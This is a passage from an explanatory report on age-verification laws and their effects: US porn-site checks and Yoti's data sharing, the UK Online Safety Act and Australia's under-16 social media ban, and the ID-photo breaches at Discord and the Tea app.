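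Those percentages are of different totals, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. A 48.1% rise for the rival does not make up for a 51% fall for a site with more visitors. In the panel, time on XVideos rose by about 33%. Google also locates users by their connection, so a person on a VPN drops out of the state's count while still visiting the same site. The search data are therefore good evidence of the direction of the change but not of how much viewing stopped.

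Both studies rely on some sites ignoring the laws, and many do. In August 2025 Minocha and colleagues visited the home pages of nearly 800,000 popular websites through connections in Texas, Georgia and New York. About 5,500 of the sites carried a voluntary label marking them as adult. In Texas and Georgia, which have age-check laws, the researchers found an age-check vendor on about 14% of the labelled sites.

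That figure is a lower bound. In a manual test of 200 labelled sites, the software found 32 of the 48 that used a vendor. If it missed the same proportion everywhere, the true share would be about 21%. The search also covered only home pages. A site that blocks a state altogether, as Pornhub does, complies with the law without showing a vendor.

Few companies owned the sites that did check ages. Of the 991 using Yoti in Georgia, 915 appear to belong to two companies, Hammy Media and Multi Media. The Texas attorney general had sued both in 2024, and both settled. Lawsuits seem to make sites check ages when a law alone does not, which suggests that the 50 hours on unrestricted sites could shrink now that *Paxton* has removed the main legal doubt. Florida sued several more site owners in August 2025.

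### What Yoti collects and passes on

Minocha and colleagues examined Yoti because more than 60% of the sites that had an age-check vendor in Texas and Georgia used it. They went through its age checks themselves, monitored the data leaving their browsers and analyzed the code Yoti sends to users. They could not see inside Yoti's servers, so they relied on the company's privacy policies for what happens there.

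Near the start of a check, the user's browser contacts two outside services that look up the user's internet address and its approximate location, down to the postcode. This reveals to both services that someone at that address is taking a Yoti check. For a face estimate, the browser then sends Yoti the photograph along with the device's memory size, processor type, system version and connection speed. The researchers saw little need for these details to estimate an age, and combined with the internet address they are probably enough to recognise the device again. Yoti may need some of them to detect fraud, but a user who agreed to a photograph would probably not expect Yoti to collect them.

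The other methods bring in more companies. The table follows Minocha and colleagues' tests and their reading of Yoti's policies.

| Method | What the user gives | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID | Photographs of the document and, if the site asks for it, of the face | Motor-vehicle authorities' association or the data broker Aristotle: name, document number, birth date. Veratad, a verification company: name, address, social security number |
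| Credit card | Card details and postcode | Stripe, a payments company. The user's bank sees a request from "YOTI LTD" |
| Email address | The address | Versium, a data company |
| Mobile number | Name, birth date, number, address | Telesign, Twilio and two others |

*Papers, Please*, a summary of research from Georgia Tech, reports that when the researchers tested Yoti's card-based age check, the payment company Stripe also received the name of the website that had requested it. Stripe could therefore connect a named cardholder with a visit to a pornographic site. Yoti later told the researchers that it had fixed this, but they had not confirmed the change when they published the summary.

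Yoti's policies say that for most methods it deletes the data as soon as the check ends. It keeps the result, with the time and method but no photograph, for up to six months, and the website may keep it longer. If a site requests human review of an ID, staff at Yoti India may handle the file and Yoti may process it for up to 28 days. The researchers found the retention statements unclear and partly contradictory. They also defeated the feature meant to guarantee that a face photograph comes straight from the camera, so users give up their data for a check that a motivated person can fool.

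Federal policy has so far encouraged data collection. Lin and colleagues note that in February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission announced it would not enforce the children's privacy law against operators that collect personal data solely to verify ages, provided they limit and secure it.

Yoti disputes part of this account. Georgia Tech said in a press release, *Online Age Checks Create a Pointless Privacy Risk*, that a leading provider shares facial photographs with third parties, and a university blog post mentioned credit card companies as recipients. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in *Yoti challenges academic research, invites independent audit of age assurance platform* that Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, called the claim about facial images "wholly false" and invited the universities to choose an independent expert to inspect the system. Tombs has the stronger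 case on credit card companies, because the paper describes Stripe receiving card details and device data and lists Yoti India as the only outside destination for face photographs. His denial does not address the location lookups or the fact that Stripe received the website's name.

By June 2026 Yoti had sent the universities a second letter and was taking advice on legal action, and neither university had publicly answered the offer of an inspection (Biometric Update's *Yoti presses universities for evidence, weighs legal action over age assurance paper*). Tombs also complained that one researcher had published a copy of Yoti's code and how to defeat it without giving the company a chance to fix the flaw.

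### Whether deterring casual access is enough

Supporters can accept most of these figures and still defend the laws. They can argue that a check will stop a ten-year-old who follows a link out of curiosity, even if a 17-year-old who wants pornography will still find it. Thomas made a similar point when he wrote that without proof of age "even clearly underage minors" could get in undetected. On this view, VPN use by adults is irrelevant, since a curious child is unlikely to set one up.

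Sites that never restricted access weaken this argument more than VPNs do. They already accounted for about half of adults' viewing time. Casual access falls only to the extent that children come across restricted sites first. Search engines may lead them to open sites instead, since people in these states now search less for Pornhub and more for its open rival.

Social media, which is exempt from the age checks, is another route to pornography. The Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) in *Paxton* includes a survey of British 16- and 17-year-olds in which 63% had seen pornography on social media and 47% on pornographic sites. They viewed it much more often on the pornographic sites, so supporters of the checks can fairly say that those sites matter most for habitual use. But the supporters' argument relies on first, accidental encounters, for which social media seems to matter more.

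Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of how minors responded. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that older teenagers would do the same. But on home computers, viewing fell more in households with children than in those without, so the laws may have stopped some viewing by children. The economists call the evidence inconclusive, and neither comparison isolates children under 13, for whom the supporters' argument is strongest.

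But if the laws do deter casual visitors, the case for demanding a licence is weaker, because a child who gives up easily would probably also give up at a less intrusive check. In the experiment, 14% of adults dropped out at the email check and 77% at the plain ID check. To justify the extra 63 percentage points, the ID check would have to stop enough children who would get past the email check but wouldn't try another site. Nobody has tested the two checks on children, so the size of that group is unknown.

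Filtering software would not require adults to prove their age. It can block every site labelled as adult, including the thousands that run no age check, but it protects only children whose parents install it. Aylo favours having the phone or computer establish its owner's age once, at setup, and signal it to each adult site. Brown and colleagues expect that this could reduce evasion through VPNs, since the signal would come from the device itself. Users could still move to sites that ignore the signal.

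## Age checks on general services in Britain and Australia

In Britain and Australia, age checks apply to discussion forums, war reporting and social networks as well as to pornographic sites. Since July 2025 Britain has required many general services to keep certain material from under-18s. Since December 2025 Australia has required large social networks to stop under-16s from holding accounts, and Britain plans a similar ban for spring 2027.

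### The British duty

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, sites that publish their own pornography have had to check ages since January 2025. Services where users post the content, such as forums and social networks, came under the Act's child-protection duties in July 2025. If children are likely to use such a service and it allows pornography or suicide, self-harm or eating-disorder content, it must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from seeing that content. The service can limit these checks to people who try to open restricted pages. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, has a code of practice that recommends checks in more cases, for instance when a service allows hateful or bullying posts and has a medium or high risk of hosting them.

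Ofcom judges age-check methods on technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Tick boxes cannot meet this standard, but Ofcom lists seven methods that can: bank records, photo ID matched to a selfie, face estimates, phone-company records, credit cards, email-based estimates and digital identity services. Some of these reveal little about the user. In a bank check, for example, the bank confirms only whether the customer is over 18 and does not pass on the date of birth, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement*. But users can choose only from the methods a service offers. The 32 services from which Ofcom demanded information offered an average of three methods each, most often face estimates, followed by photo ID.

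A service that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom also lets services comply by blocking all visitors from Britain instead of putting safety measures in place. The adult site First Time Videos paid an £80,000 fine from Ofcom and then blocked British users, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Some small forums on parenting, green living and playing games on Linux closed or cut back their operations because they feared the fines, so adults lost access without ever seeing an age check. Open Rights Group's *Online Safety Act Parliamentary Petition Debate Briefing* (2025) presented these closures to MPs as one of the Act's unintended harms.

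### The lawful material behind the checks

On 25 July 2025 Reddit began asking British users for a photo of a government ID or a live selfie before they could open restricted communities. The vendor Persona runs the checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) collected user reports that the restricted communities included r/sexualassault, r/stopsmoking and r/periods, as well as forums for LGBTQ+ support and conflict reporting. Users also named r/poker and r/vexillology, a forum about flags.

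A woman who wanted to read other survivors' accounts on r/sexualassault would have had to photograph her passport or her face first. A 16-year-old survivor could not have read them, because the check enforces a minimum age of 18.

EFF's list relies on user reports, and EFF campaigns against age checks. Journalists confirmed the wider pattern, though not the restrictions on those particular forums. The BBC's *Some Gaza and Ukraine posts blocked under new age checks* found restrictions on X and Reddit that covered posts about the two wars, as well as parliamentary debates on grooming gangs. Byline Times' *Age-Gated* (2025) confirmed restrictions on posts about war crimes and humanitarian crises. In *The perverse outcomes of the Online Safety Act* (2025), the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch reports that one of its writers was asked for ID on a Reddit thread of joke names for fantasy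 football teams.

How much material the checks restricted is unknown. In the University of Glasgow blog post *Is the Online Safety Act censoring sexual health content?*, Kelley (2026) found no adequate data on the Act's effect on sexual health information almost a year after its duties began. Most of the examples come from X and Reddit, partly because restricted posts are easiest to identify there, as the *Columbia Journalism Review* points out. Other platforms may have restricted as much without anyone noticing. The *Review* also reports that users later regained access to some of the Gaza posts on X.

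The security engineer Alec Muffett offers a convincing explanation for the Reddit cases. For about 20 years, Reddit has labelled individual posts and entire forums "not safe for work" to warn readers, who then decided for themselves whether to continue. Once the label triggered a compulsory age check, labelling a forum closed everything in it to people who had not proved their age. The label presumably covered anything a reader might not want on an office screen, which is far more than the Act lists.

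EFF argues that the Act defines harm so broadly that these restrictions are what its drafters intended. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's list of harms, which includes nothing resembling advice on periods or giving up smoking. Byline Times' sources blame platforms for going well beyond the law, and the government says platforms also have "clear and unequivocal duties" to protect free expression. Both are probably right about the text of the law, but platforms have a stronger incentive to restrict too much than too little. In September 2026 Ofcom fined the pornographic site Xgroovy £700,000 for failing to keep children out. A platform that mistakenly puts a support forum behind a check annoys some of its users, and few of them will complain publicly about losing access to a forum on sexual assault.

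### Proving an age of 16 without a passport

Under the planned British ban, ten of the biggest platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, will have to keep out under-16s (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK social media ban*). Many adults will have to prove their age too. In DSIT's *June progress statement*, the technology secretary asked Ofcom to work out how a platform could reliably tell that someone is over 16. In October 2026, Ofcom listed four methods: photo ID matched to a selfie, bank records, digital identity services and age estimates from facial images. It left out credit cards, phone-company records and email checks because they show only that a person is at least 18. Adults may still use these checks (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*).

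*UK social media ban* (Love Ballymena, 2026) reports Ofcom's estimates that about 94% of people aged 16 and over hold a passport or driving licence and that about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 hold neither. Stanciuc gives the 94% as the figure for 16- and 17-year-olds alone, but the UK has roughly 1.6 million people of that age, and 6% of them would be under 100,000, well below Ofcom's 150,000. If 6% of everyone aged 16 and over lacks both documents, that is more than three million people.

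About 90% of 16- and 17-year-olds have a bank account, but bank records are probably less useful for checking the ages of those without identity documents, because people usually need identification to open an account. If having no account were unrelated to having no document, only about 15,000 teenagers would lack both. The true number is probably much higher. Stanciuc notes that all four methods depend on some form of photo ID.

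Ofcom concedes that people without photo ID "will likely need to take steps to obtain one", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026). Some will be able to use a digital identity service such as the Young Scot card, and others will look old enough to pass a facial age estimate. The rest will have to apply for a document, and often pay for it, before they can have an account they are legally entitled to.

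### Why face estimates fail near the age limit

Facial age estimation requires no document, so it should help people who have none, but it helps them least when they are close to the age limit. Ofcom says the software can be wrong by several years around the age of 16. A three-year error does not matter for a 40-year-old, but it means the software could estimate a 17-year-old's age as anything from 14 to 20.

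Suppose, in a made-up example, that age estimates follow a bell curve around a person's true age with a standard deviation of three years, so about two-thirds fall within three years of the truth. The table gives the share of people at each age who would pass if the service admitted everyone who looked 16 or older, and if it admitted only those who looked 19 or older.

| True age | Pass if they must look 16 | Pass if they must look 19 |
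|---|---|---|
| 13 | 16% | 2% |
| 15 | 37% | 9% |
| 17 | 63% | 25% |
| 20 | 91% | 63% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 98% |

The right-hand column shows the kind of buffer Ofcom recommends, which it calls a "challenge age" and compares to Challenge 25, the rule British shops use for alcohol. In the example, the higher threshold cuts the share of 15-year-olds admitted from 37% to 9%. It also sends 75% of 17-year-olds to a second check, up from 37%. The second check will usually require a document, and 17-year-olds are among the people least likely to have one. Yoti's results at a limit of 18 in Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial followed the same pattern.

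A bias against one group affects results in the same narrow range of ages. Suppose the software underestimates one group's ages by two years on average. With the threshold at 19, 9% of 17-year-olds in that group would pass, compared with 25% of other 17-year-olds. Among 25-year-olds, 9% of the group would fail, compared with 2% of everyone else. Almost no 40-year-olds would fail in either group, so the average error rate across all adults could be low and hide the difference. Some services Ofcom examined had tested for such gaps between demographic groups and retrained their software when they found them.

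Kelley notes that transgender and non-binary people in Britain rely heavily on online services for sexual health information because few clinics offer care suited to them. An age check that wrongly blocks them from a forum for such advice is therefore especially harmful.

### After a failed check

People who fail an age check can usually try again. Ofcom found that some services let users try a different method, some only let them repeat the same one, and some had staff who could review a decision. Many had no appeal process. Only six of the 32 services gave Ofcom figures on how many appeals they had upheld, so most either do not know or would not say how often they wrongly turn people away.

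Other data from the same services cannot fill the gap. On average, the services found 57.8% of the users who completed a check between July and November 2025 to be 18 or over, or above the service's challenge age. The other 42.2% included children whom the check correctly stopped and adults who looked too young and went on to a second check. Ofcom cannot tell how many of those adults eventually got through. Separating correct from false rejections would require knowing each user's real age.

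EFF collected complaints from adult Reddit users who had complied with the age checks but were still locked out or repeatedly asked for ID. Other users got past Persona's face check with video-game characters and meme images.

### What the British checks achieved

The 32 services completed more than 69 million checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. That count leaves out everyone who left when asked for a check, as most adults asked for ID did in the American experiment with film clips.

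More British children are meeting age checks stronger than typing in a birth date. Ofcom found that, among children aged 8 to 17 who had a social media profile and had ever had to prove their age, 25% recalled such a check in July 2025 and 43% did by January 2026. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports that 51% of children using popular services had faced some request to prove their age, up from 41% before the duties began. If the two sets of figures describe the same children, about 22% of them had met a stronger check by January, up from about 10%.

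Age checks do not necessarily protect the children who meet them, and Ofcom's evidence that they do is strongest for pornography. Its researchers tracked the devices of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026 and surveyed older children and parents. They found that some children still look for pornography but that a check often seems to put them off. This gives some support to the argument by American supporters of age checks that a check stops casual visitors. But almost half of the pornographic services that children visited had no check, and children could find them through search engines. As in the American states, sites that introduced checks lost visitors and some sites without them gained visitors.

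In Ofcom's research, 5% of children said they had got round an age check, and 16% believed they could. Ofcom describes circumvention as low but acknowledges that children may underreport it. They have little reason to tell a researcher about a method that still works. The 5% figure also leaves out children who move to a site with no check, which is the easiest way to avoid one.

The results are weaker on social media. Several of the most popular services among children rely on age inference, which Ofcom does not accept as highly effective. Ofcom says that some of these systems may have missed large numbers of children, and it wants the services to replace inference or back it up with an accepted method. Most of the replacements would involve adults showing their face, providing a document or linking to their bank.

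### What happened in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, certain platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts, according to *Under the new age restrictions* (2026) by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The law also forbids platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age. Users whom a platform judges to be under 16 lose their accounts. Children and parents face no penalties, according to CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*.

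According to the first figures, published in eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, platforms removed access in the first half of December to about 4.7 million accounts that they had identified as belonging to under-16s. The platforms supplied that total, which counts accounts rather than children, and one child may have several. Some accounts may have been dormant, and others may have belonged to people over 16 whom the software had misjudged.

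A survey of families gave a more modest result. eSafety, which is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, reported that the share of under-16s with a social media account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1% by March 2026, three months after the rule began. The true drop may be smaller than this fall of about one-fifth, because some children may not have wanted to admit to an account that the platform should have closed. The survey also had no comparison group of similar children living without the rule.

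eSafety found that most young people who had accounts before the rule had kept them or made new ones, and blamed the platforms for running their age checks badly. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* named Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. eSafety (2026) opened investigations into all five and aimed to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year.

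Differences between platforms are some evidence for eSafety's explanation. The share of children who still had accounts, and how far it had fallen, varied substantially. If the limits of the technology were the whole problem, platforms with access to the same vendors should have done about equally badly. But the platforms also have different audiences. A platform popular with 15-year-olds has a harder task than one whose underage users are mostly 11, because software confuses 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds much more often.

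Stricter enforcement can also harm people who are old enough to have accounts. A platform can catch more 15-year-olds by raising the age that users must appear to be, but it will then ask more 16- and 17-year-olds and young adults for proof of age. The Australian results so far count the children who kept accounts. A full assessment would also count the people over 16 who lost theirs and how many got them back.

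### Whether less proof would do

Ofcom holds that a check can be both effective and private if the platform chooses well. Melanie Dawes, its chief executive, said of the four methods for the under-16 ban that "they must preserve privacy, they must protect people's data", according to Stanciuc. She left the choice to platforms, arguing that countries with strict rules for pornographic sites had found that the rules did not work. She also expects "motivated children" to get round the checks, as some do with alcohol laws. Jackson reports that Ofcom will monitor this and publish its findings within a year of the ban.

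Opponents do not trust companies with that choice. More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Online Safety Act soon after the July 2025 duties began. Jackson says many adults are unwilling to give biometric or financial data to firms they have never heard of, and the theft of British users' identity documents held for the chat service Discord gave them a concrete reason. EFF rejects age checks altogether, arguing that even when the technical loopholes close, teenagers will find what they want on sites with less moderation.

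Lueks and colleagues, whose review is more open to some forms of age assurance, describe a German system that varies the proof of age with the material. For hardcore pornography and extreme violence, a provider must identify users reliably and authenticate them on every visit. For material that is merely unsuitable for younger teenagers, it can restrict the hours when the material is available, attach an age label that filtering software reads, or use a light check such as asking for an identity card number. European data-protection guidance similarly treats extensive document checks as generally disproportionate where the risk is low.

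Under such a scheme, a forum about periods or giving up smoking would need at most an age label, and adults could read it without proving their age. Parents who wanted to block it could use a filter. Reddit's old warning label worked similarly. The drawback is that a child whose parents installed no filter could also read the forum, though for these subjects that does little harm and may do some good.

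Ofcom has accepted one way for platforms to ask for less personal data under the under-16 ban. Jackson reports that some people with existing accounts may not need a check if the platform already has reliable information that they are old enough. Someone who has had an account for 16 years, for example, must be over 16. Ofcom rejects inference from this kind of data as a way to identify children because it is much less accurate for that purpose. The exemption does not help teenagers or recent arrivals in the country, who have little account history and may also have no British identity document.

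Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants protections built into smartphones and switched on by default. Ofcom is also considering protections in app stores and will report on them by January 2027. A single check on the phone could replace dozens of separate ones and reduce the number of companies that receive images of people's faces or passports. But anyone wrongly classed as a child would lose access to every restricted service on the phone, so a working appeal process would matter even more than it does now.

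## Discord's identity documents and the 2025 breach

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, let people whose age it had misjudged appeal by sending its support staff a photograph of their ID. In September 2025 intruders got into the support system, and Discord estimates that they may have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users. The intruders claimed to have more than two million such photographs.

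### How the photographs reached customer support

In 2025 Discord began using face scans and document checks to separate adults from teenagers, first in a trial and then across Britain to comply with the Online Safety Act. British users had to pass a check run by the vendor k-ID to open age-restricted channels or to unblur images that Discord's filters had flagged as sexual. Discord told them that the video selfie used to estimate their age would never leave their device. It also promised to delete images of identity documents right after confirming the user's age group.

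During the trial, Discord said that neither it nor its vendors would store what users submitted, according to a copy of The Verge's report, *Discord age verification face id scan experiment*. Users whose age the software misjudged could try again or ask for a manual review, and anyone wrongly banned as too young could appeal.

The appeal collected far more than the face scan did. On an older help page, Discord told locked-out users to send its Trust & Safety team a support request with a photo of themselves holding a piece of paper with their Discord username and a photo ID showing their date of birth. According to EFF, Discord used to route ID uploads through its general ticketing system, where outside contractors also worked. Discord's deletion promises covered images from the main check, but a photo attached to a support ticket could stay there.

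The appeal photograph was also more revealing than a scanned passport because it showed the user's face, legal name and username together. Anyone who obtained it could look up what that person had written under the username in any public community. Discord now says its age checks are designed so that the vendor cannot connect a person's identity to their account.

Most people who sent Discord an identity document had probably done nothing wrong. A child's genuine ID would only have confirmed that Discord was right, so appealing made sense mainly for people Discord had misjudged. Adults whose first face scan gave the right answer never had to send Discord a document. Biometric Update's *Discord partner’s manual age verification data breach includes selfies* traces the stolen photographs to appeals against k-ID's face-based age estimates. Some of the photographs may instead have come from people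 Discord had locked out after another user reported them as underage, because the older help page was written for those users.

### The break-in

Discord's *Notice of Data Incident*, a letter to affected users filed in Massachusetts, states that someone entered the company's customer service platform through a compromised vendor device between 20 and 22 September 2025. Discord removed the intruder on 22 September, discovered three days later that the intrusion had affected users' data, and announced the breach on 3 October. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility. The attackers said they used the account of a support agent employed by an outsourcing company and kept access for 58 hours, which fits Discord's dates.

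The intruders wanted a ransom. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), they may also have taken names, email addresses, IP addresses, purchase histories, the last four digits of credit cards and users' messages to support staff. Discord said the intruders did not get passwords, full card numbers or messages outside customer support. It offered affected users 12 months of free credit monitoring, which helps against fraudulent loans but not against the exposure of a real name that a user had kept separate from their Discord username.

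The support system must have held many old ID photographs. For the intruders to collect 70,000 people's IDs from new appeals alone, about 29,000 people a day would have had to send one during the breach. If Discord had deleted each photograph after deciding the appeal, the intruders would have found only those from open cases. Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach* points out that no regulator had required or recommended keeping the documents. The final report of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial had warned against this kind of over-retention weeks earlier.

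### How many documents the intruders took

Discord first reported a "small number" of ID images, then six days later put the number of users at about 70,000, according to Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*. The attackers claimed to have 1.6 terabytes of data on 5.5 million people, including 2.1 million ID photographs, according to TechRadar's *Discord reveals more on data breach*. They reportedly demanded $5 million, then $3.5 million. Discord called the attackers' numbers incorrect and refused to pay.

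The attackers had reason to overstate their figure to make the theft look worth $5 million, and Discord had reason to understate its own to reassure its users. The figures also measure different things, since Discord counted people and the attackers counted photographs.

The attackers' claim of 2.1 million photographs is hard to believe given their own breakdown of the data. Techlomedia (2025) reports that they described 8.4 million support tickets, of which about 521,000 concerned age verification. If all the photographs came from those 521,000 tickets, each ticket would have held about four on average, although the help page asked for one. Some users may have sent several after a rejection, but probably not enough to produce that average.

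The intruders may have been able to reach the IDs of more than 70,000 people. Discord said that it had "identified" about 70,000 affected users, which does not rule out others. The 521,000 tickets could include more victims, although some people probably opened several tickets and some tickets may never have contained a photograph. The true number of people whose IDs were within reach is probably well below two million.

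### Who was responsible

On 9 October Discord named 5CA, a Dutch customer-service contractor, as the company the attackers had breached. 5CA denied this, saying that none of its systems were involved and that it "has not handled any government-issued IDs for this client" (Stahie, 2025, *Discord Data Breach*). Zendesk, which the gaming site TheGamer had identified as Discord's customer support provider, also denied being hacked.

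In its later *Holding statement regarding Security Incident*, 5CA attributed the breach, based on preliminary information, to "human error" by an employee who worked as a customer service representative for the client. The company revoked the employee's access and suspended them, but still maintained that the attack had taken place outside its systems.

Most of these statements can be true together, because an intruder who uses a support agent's account doesn't have to break into the agent's employer or find a flaw in the support software. Discord told the public that this was "not a breach of Discord", but in its letter to users it wrote that the intruder had entered "our customer service platform". The letter better shows who could have prevented the loss. Whichever contractor the agent worked for, Discord had designed an appeal that required an ID photograph, and it could have required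 staff to delete the photograph afterwards.

Discord says its vendor used the ID photographs to review age appeals, but 5CA says it handled no IDs for Discord. 5CA could still be the source if its statement is true, contrary to Stahie's reasoning, because an agent's account may be able to open tickets that the agent's employer never had to process. The share of the ticket archive that one support account could open may have mattered more than which company employed its owner.

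### The worldwide plan and the Persona test

In February 2026 Discord announced age checks for users worldwide, and many people thought everyone would have to submit a face scan or an ID. In Discord's *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*, co-founder and chief technology officer Stanislav Vishnevskiy apologised for explaining the plan badly and postponed it to the second half of the year. He wrote that more than 90% of users would never have to verify their age and acknowledged that the breach had made people more sceptical. Discord had by then stopped working with the support contractor.

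Users had also discovered that Discord had tested another vendor, Persona, which also checks identities for AI companies, in Britain that January. MediaPost's *Discord Ditches Age-Verification Partner Following User Backlash* quotes a since-deleted passage from Discord's help pages, which told users that their information would be "temporarily stored for up to 7 days". For document checks, everything except the photograph and date of birth would be blurred. Discord had not listed Persona as a partner, and only a few months earlier it had told British users that video selfies would never leave their devices.

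Vishnevskiy said that Discord had decided not to continue with Persona because any company estimating ages from faces would now have to do so entirely on the user's device, and Persona did not. He also wrote that "all data was deleted after completing verification", which suggests it was kept for less than seven days. Users could not check either statement.

On 24 February, Fortune (2026) reported that Persona files had been found exposed online. Techdirt, a technology-policy blog, described the discovery as a "massive surveillance stack" behind age checks. That description is a claim about what Persona's software does with the people it checks, whereas the finding was that files were exposed. Neither is evidence that anyone took a Discord user's passport image. If Persona kept to the seven-day limit, it had deleted the last images from the January test by 7 February, more than two weeks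 before Fortune's report.

### Leaks at other companies

Unusually, the companies that ran Discord's age checks do not seem to have lost any data, and Discord says none of them was involved in the breach. By contrast, the driving licences on sale in August 2026 apparently came from an attack on IDScan, the firm that had examined them. The sellers advertised about 2,000 times as many licences as the IDs Discord acknowledged. By 7 September, IDScan faced four proposed class actions, according to *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026).

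Another breach had exposed an identity database that Australian bars had to use. Techdirt reported in May 2024 that this happened hours after the Australian government approved a trial of online age checks (the report is linked from the site's *data breach* page). Like the people who showed their licences at IDScan's client businesses, the bar customers had handed over their details to make an ordinary purchase.

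Discord communities can add further risks. *Double Counter Breach Exposes Data Tied to 28 Million Discord Accounts* (Kicevski, 2026) reports a breach at a company whose security tools many communities use. Discord has promised to document every verification vendor it works with, but that documentation would not necessarily cover tools chosen by the people who run a community.

A face estimate that stays on the phone leaves no collection of images to steal, so Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, goes too far when he concludes from the IDScan leak that "There is no safe age verification." But such an estimate still makes mistakes, and the people it misjudges need another way to prove their age. Discord initially asked them for a photograph of their passport or licence, so the more private check still led to a collection of the most sensitive documents.

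### What Discord asks for now

Discord launched its revised system worldwide on 22 September 2026. It now sorts accounts as adult, teen or unconfirmed, using signals such as the age of the account and the kinds of communities the user has joined. Discord says that it does not look at messages or calls and that the method is as accurate as biometric checks. Teen and unconfirmed users can still message friends and join voice calls, but they cannot open age-restricted content.

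Discord does not use this automatic sorting in Britain, where users must confirm their age to see restricted material. Discord's figure of over 90% of users avoiding a check does not apply to users in Britain because Ofcom's standard is stricter.

People the system does not recognise as adults can choose among several methods, depending on their country and device. The table is based on Discord's description, which outsiders cannot fully verify.

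| Method | What the user provides | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Video selfie | A short clip or picture of the face | Software estimates the age on the user's device, and the image never leaves it |
| ID scan | A photograph of an ID and a selfie | k-ID compares them and deletes both once it has confirmed the age |
| Credit card | Card details | The payments company Stripe checks the card and keeps limited records, including its last four digits |
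| Apple or Google app store | Permission to share an age range | Discord receives the range but not the birth date |
| Google Wallet | A passport already stored there | Discord receives the age result and the issuing country |
| AgeKey | A reusable proof of age, set up with a selfie, ID or card | The user can present it to other services without repeating the check |

The app-store method would have spared many of the people in the 2025 breach from photographing an ID, if the store already had their correct age.

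Discord has also changed the appeal process. Under an intermediate version of its help page, banned users had to scan an ID and take a selfie inside the app, and Discord promised that vendors would delete the documents "quickly". Users who still disagreed with the result could contact support. Banned users can now choose among the same kinds of methods as everyone else, and Discord also promises to delete their documents once it has confirmed their age. If the result is wrong, Discord asks them to try again.

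This closes the route by which ID photographs reached the ticketing system. It may also make things harder for people whom every available method misjudges. Discord limits how often users can repeat some methods, and its instructions offer another attempt but no human reviewer. Discord could bring back human review without keeping the photographs by having a reviewer look at each ID once and record only the decision.

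Discord faces official scrutiny over both data protection and child safety. After the breach, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, said it was assessing Discord's report, according to IBTimes UK's *Discord Data Breach 2025*. In October 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company for negligence, deceptive practices and creating a public nuisance. *Florida Attorney General sues Discord, claims messaging site is ‘public nuisance’* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the suit concerns Discord's claims about child safety and its age verification. If Florida wins and Discord has to be more certain of its users' ages, it will probably have to ask more people for a face scan, a card or an ID.

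## Tea, a dating-safety app that asked women for identity photographs

Tea is an American app on which women warn each other about men they have dated. It admitted only women and asked each new user for a photograph to prove she was one. In July 2025 strangers copied thousands of these photographs and used them to rank and ridicule the women in them. Discord's appeal process had collected documents from people its software misjudged, but Tea collected a photograph from everyone who joined, the same people the check was meant to protect.

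### What Tea offered, and why only to women

A woman could look up a man on Tea and read what others had written about him. She could post his name and photograph, give him a red or green flag, search criminal records and phone numbers, and look for copies of his pictures elsewhere online, according to the Daily Herald's *Women sue Tea app after data breach spilled users’ private information*. Sean Cook, a former manager at a software company, released the app in 2023. In July 2025 it reached the top of Apple's US download chart.

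Women were already doing much the same on Facebook, in more than 200 city groups called Are We Dating the Same Guy. The groups' experience explains why Tea wanted to keep men out. *How Tea's Founder Convinced Millions of Women to Spill Their Secrets*, an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media, reports that men had organised to expose the identities of group members. The groups' founder said that a man who wanted to stop them had thrown a rock through her family's window. Cook's fiancée at the time tried to recruit the founder in 2023, writing that Tea had "all the safety measures that Facebook lacked" and more to ensure that only women got in.

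Some users found the warnings valuable. *Spilling the Tea* (Vollert, 2026) describes a woman who stopped seeing a man after learning of sexual assault allegations against him. She later found many anonymous users making the same allegations on Tea, which reassured her that she had been right. Several anonymous posts can repeat one rumour, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports, but a woman deciding whether to meet a stranger may reasonably act on weak evidence.

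### The photograph and the promise to delete it

Tea at first required both a selfie and an identity document, which it later described as "an added layer of safety" to ensure that only women signed up. It said it dropped the document requirement in 2023. A journalist who joined just before the breach had to give a screen name, a birthday and a selfie, and then found 13,462 requests ahead of hers, with an estimated wait of 72 hours (InsideHook's *Could the Dating Safety App Tea Still Work?*).

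Tea promised in its privacy policy that selfies were "deleted immediately" after the check, TechSpot reported. The breach showed that Tea still held about 13,000 selfies and identity photographs from its checks. All of them dated from before 24 February 2024, so Tea had kept even the newest for 17 months.

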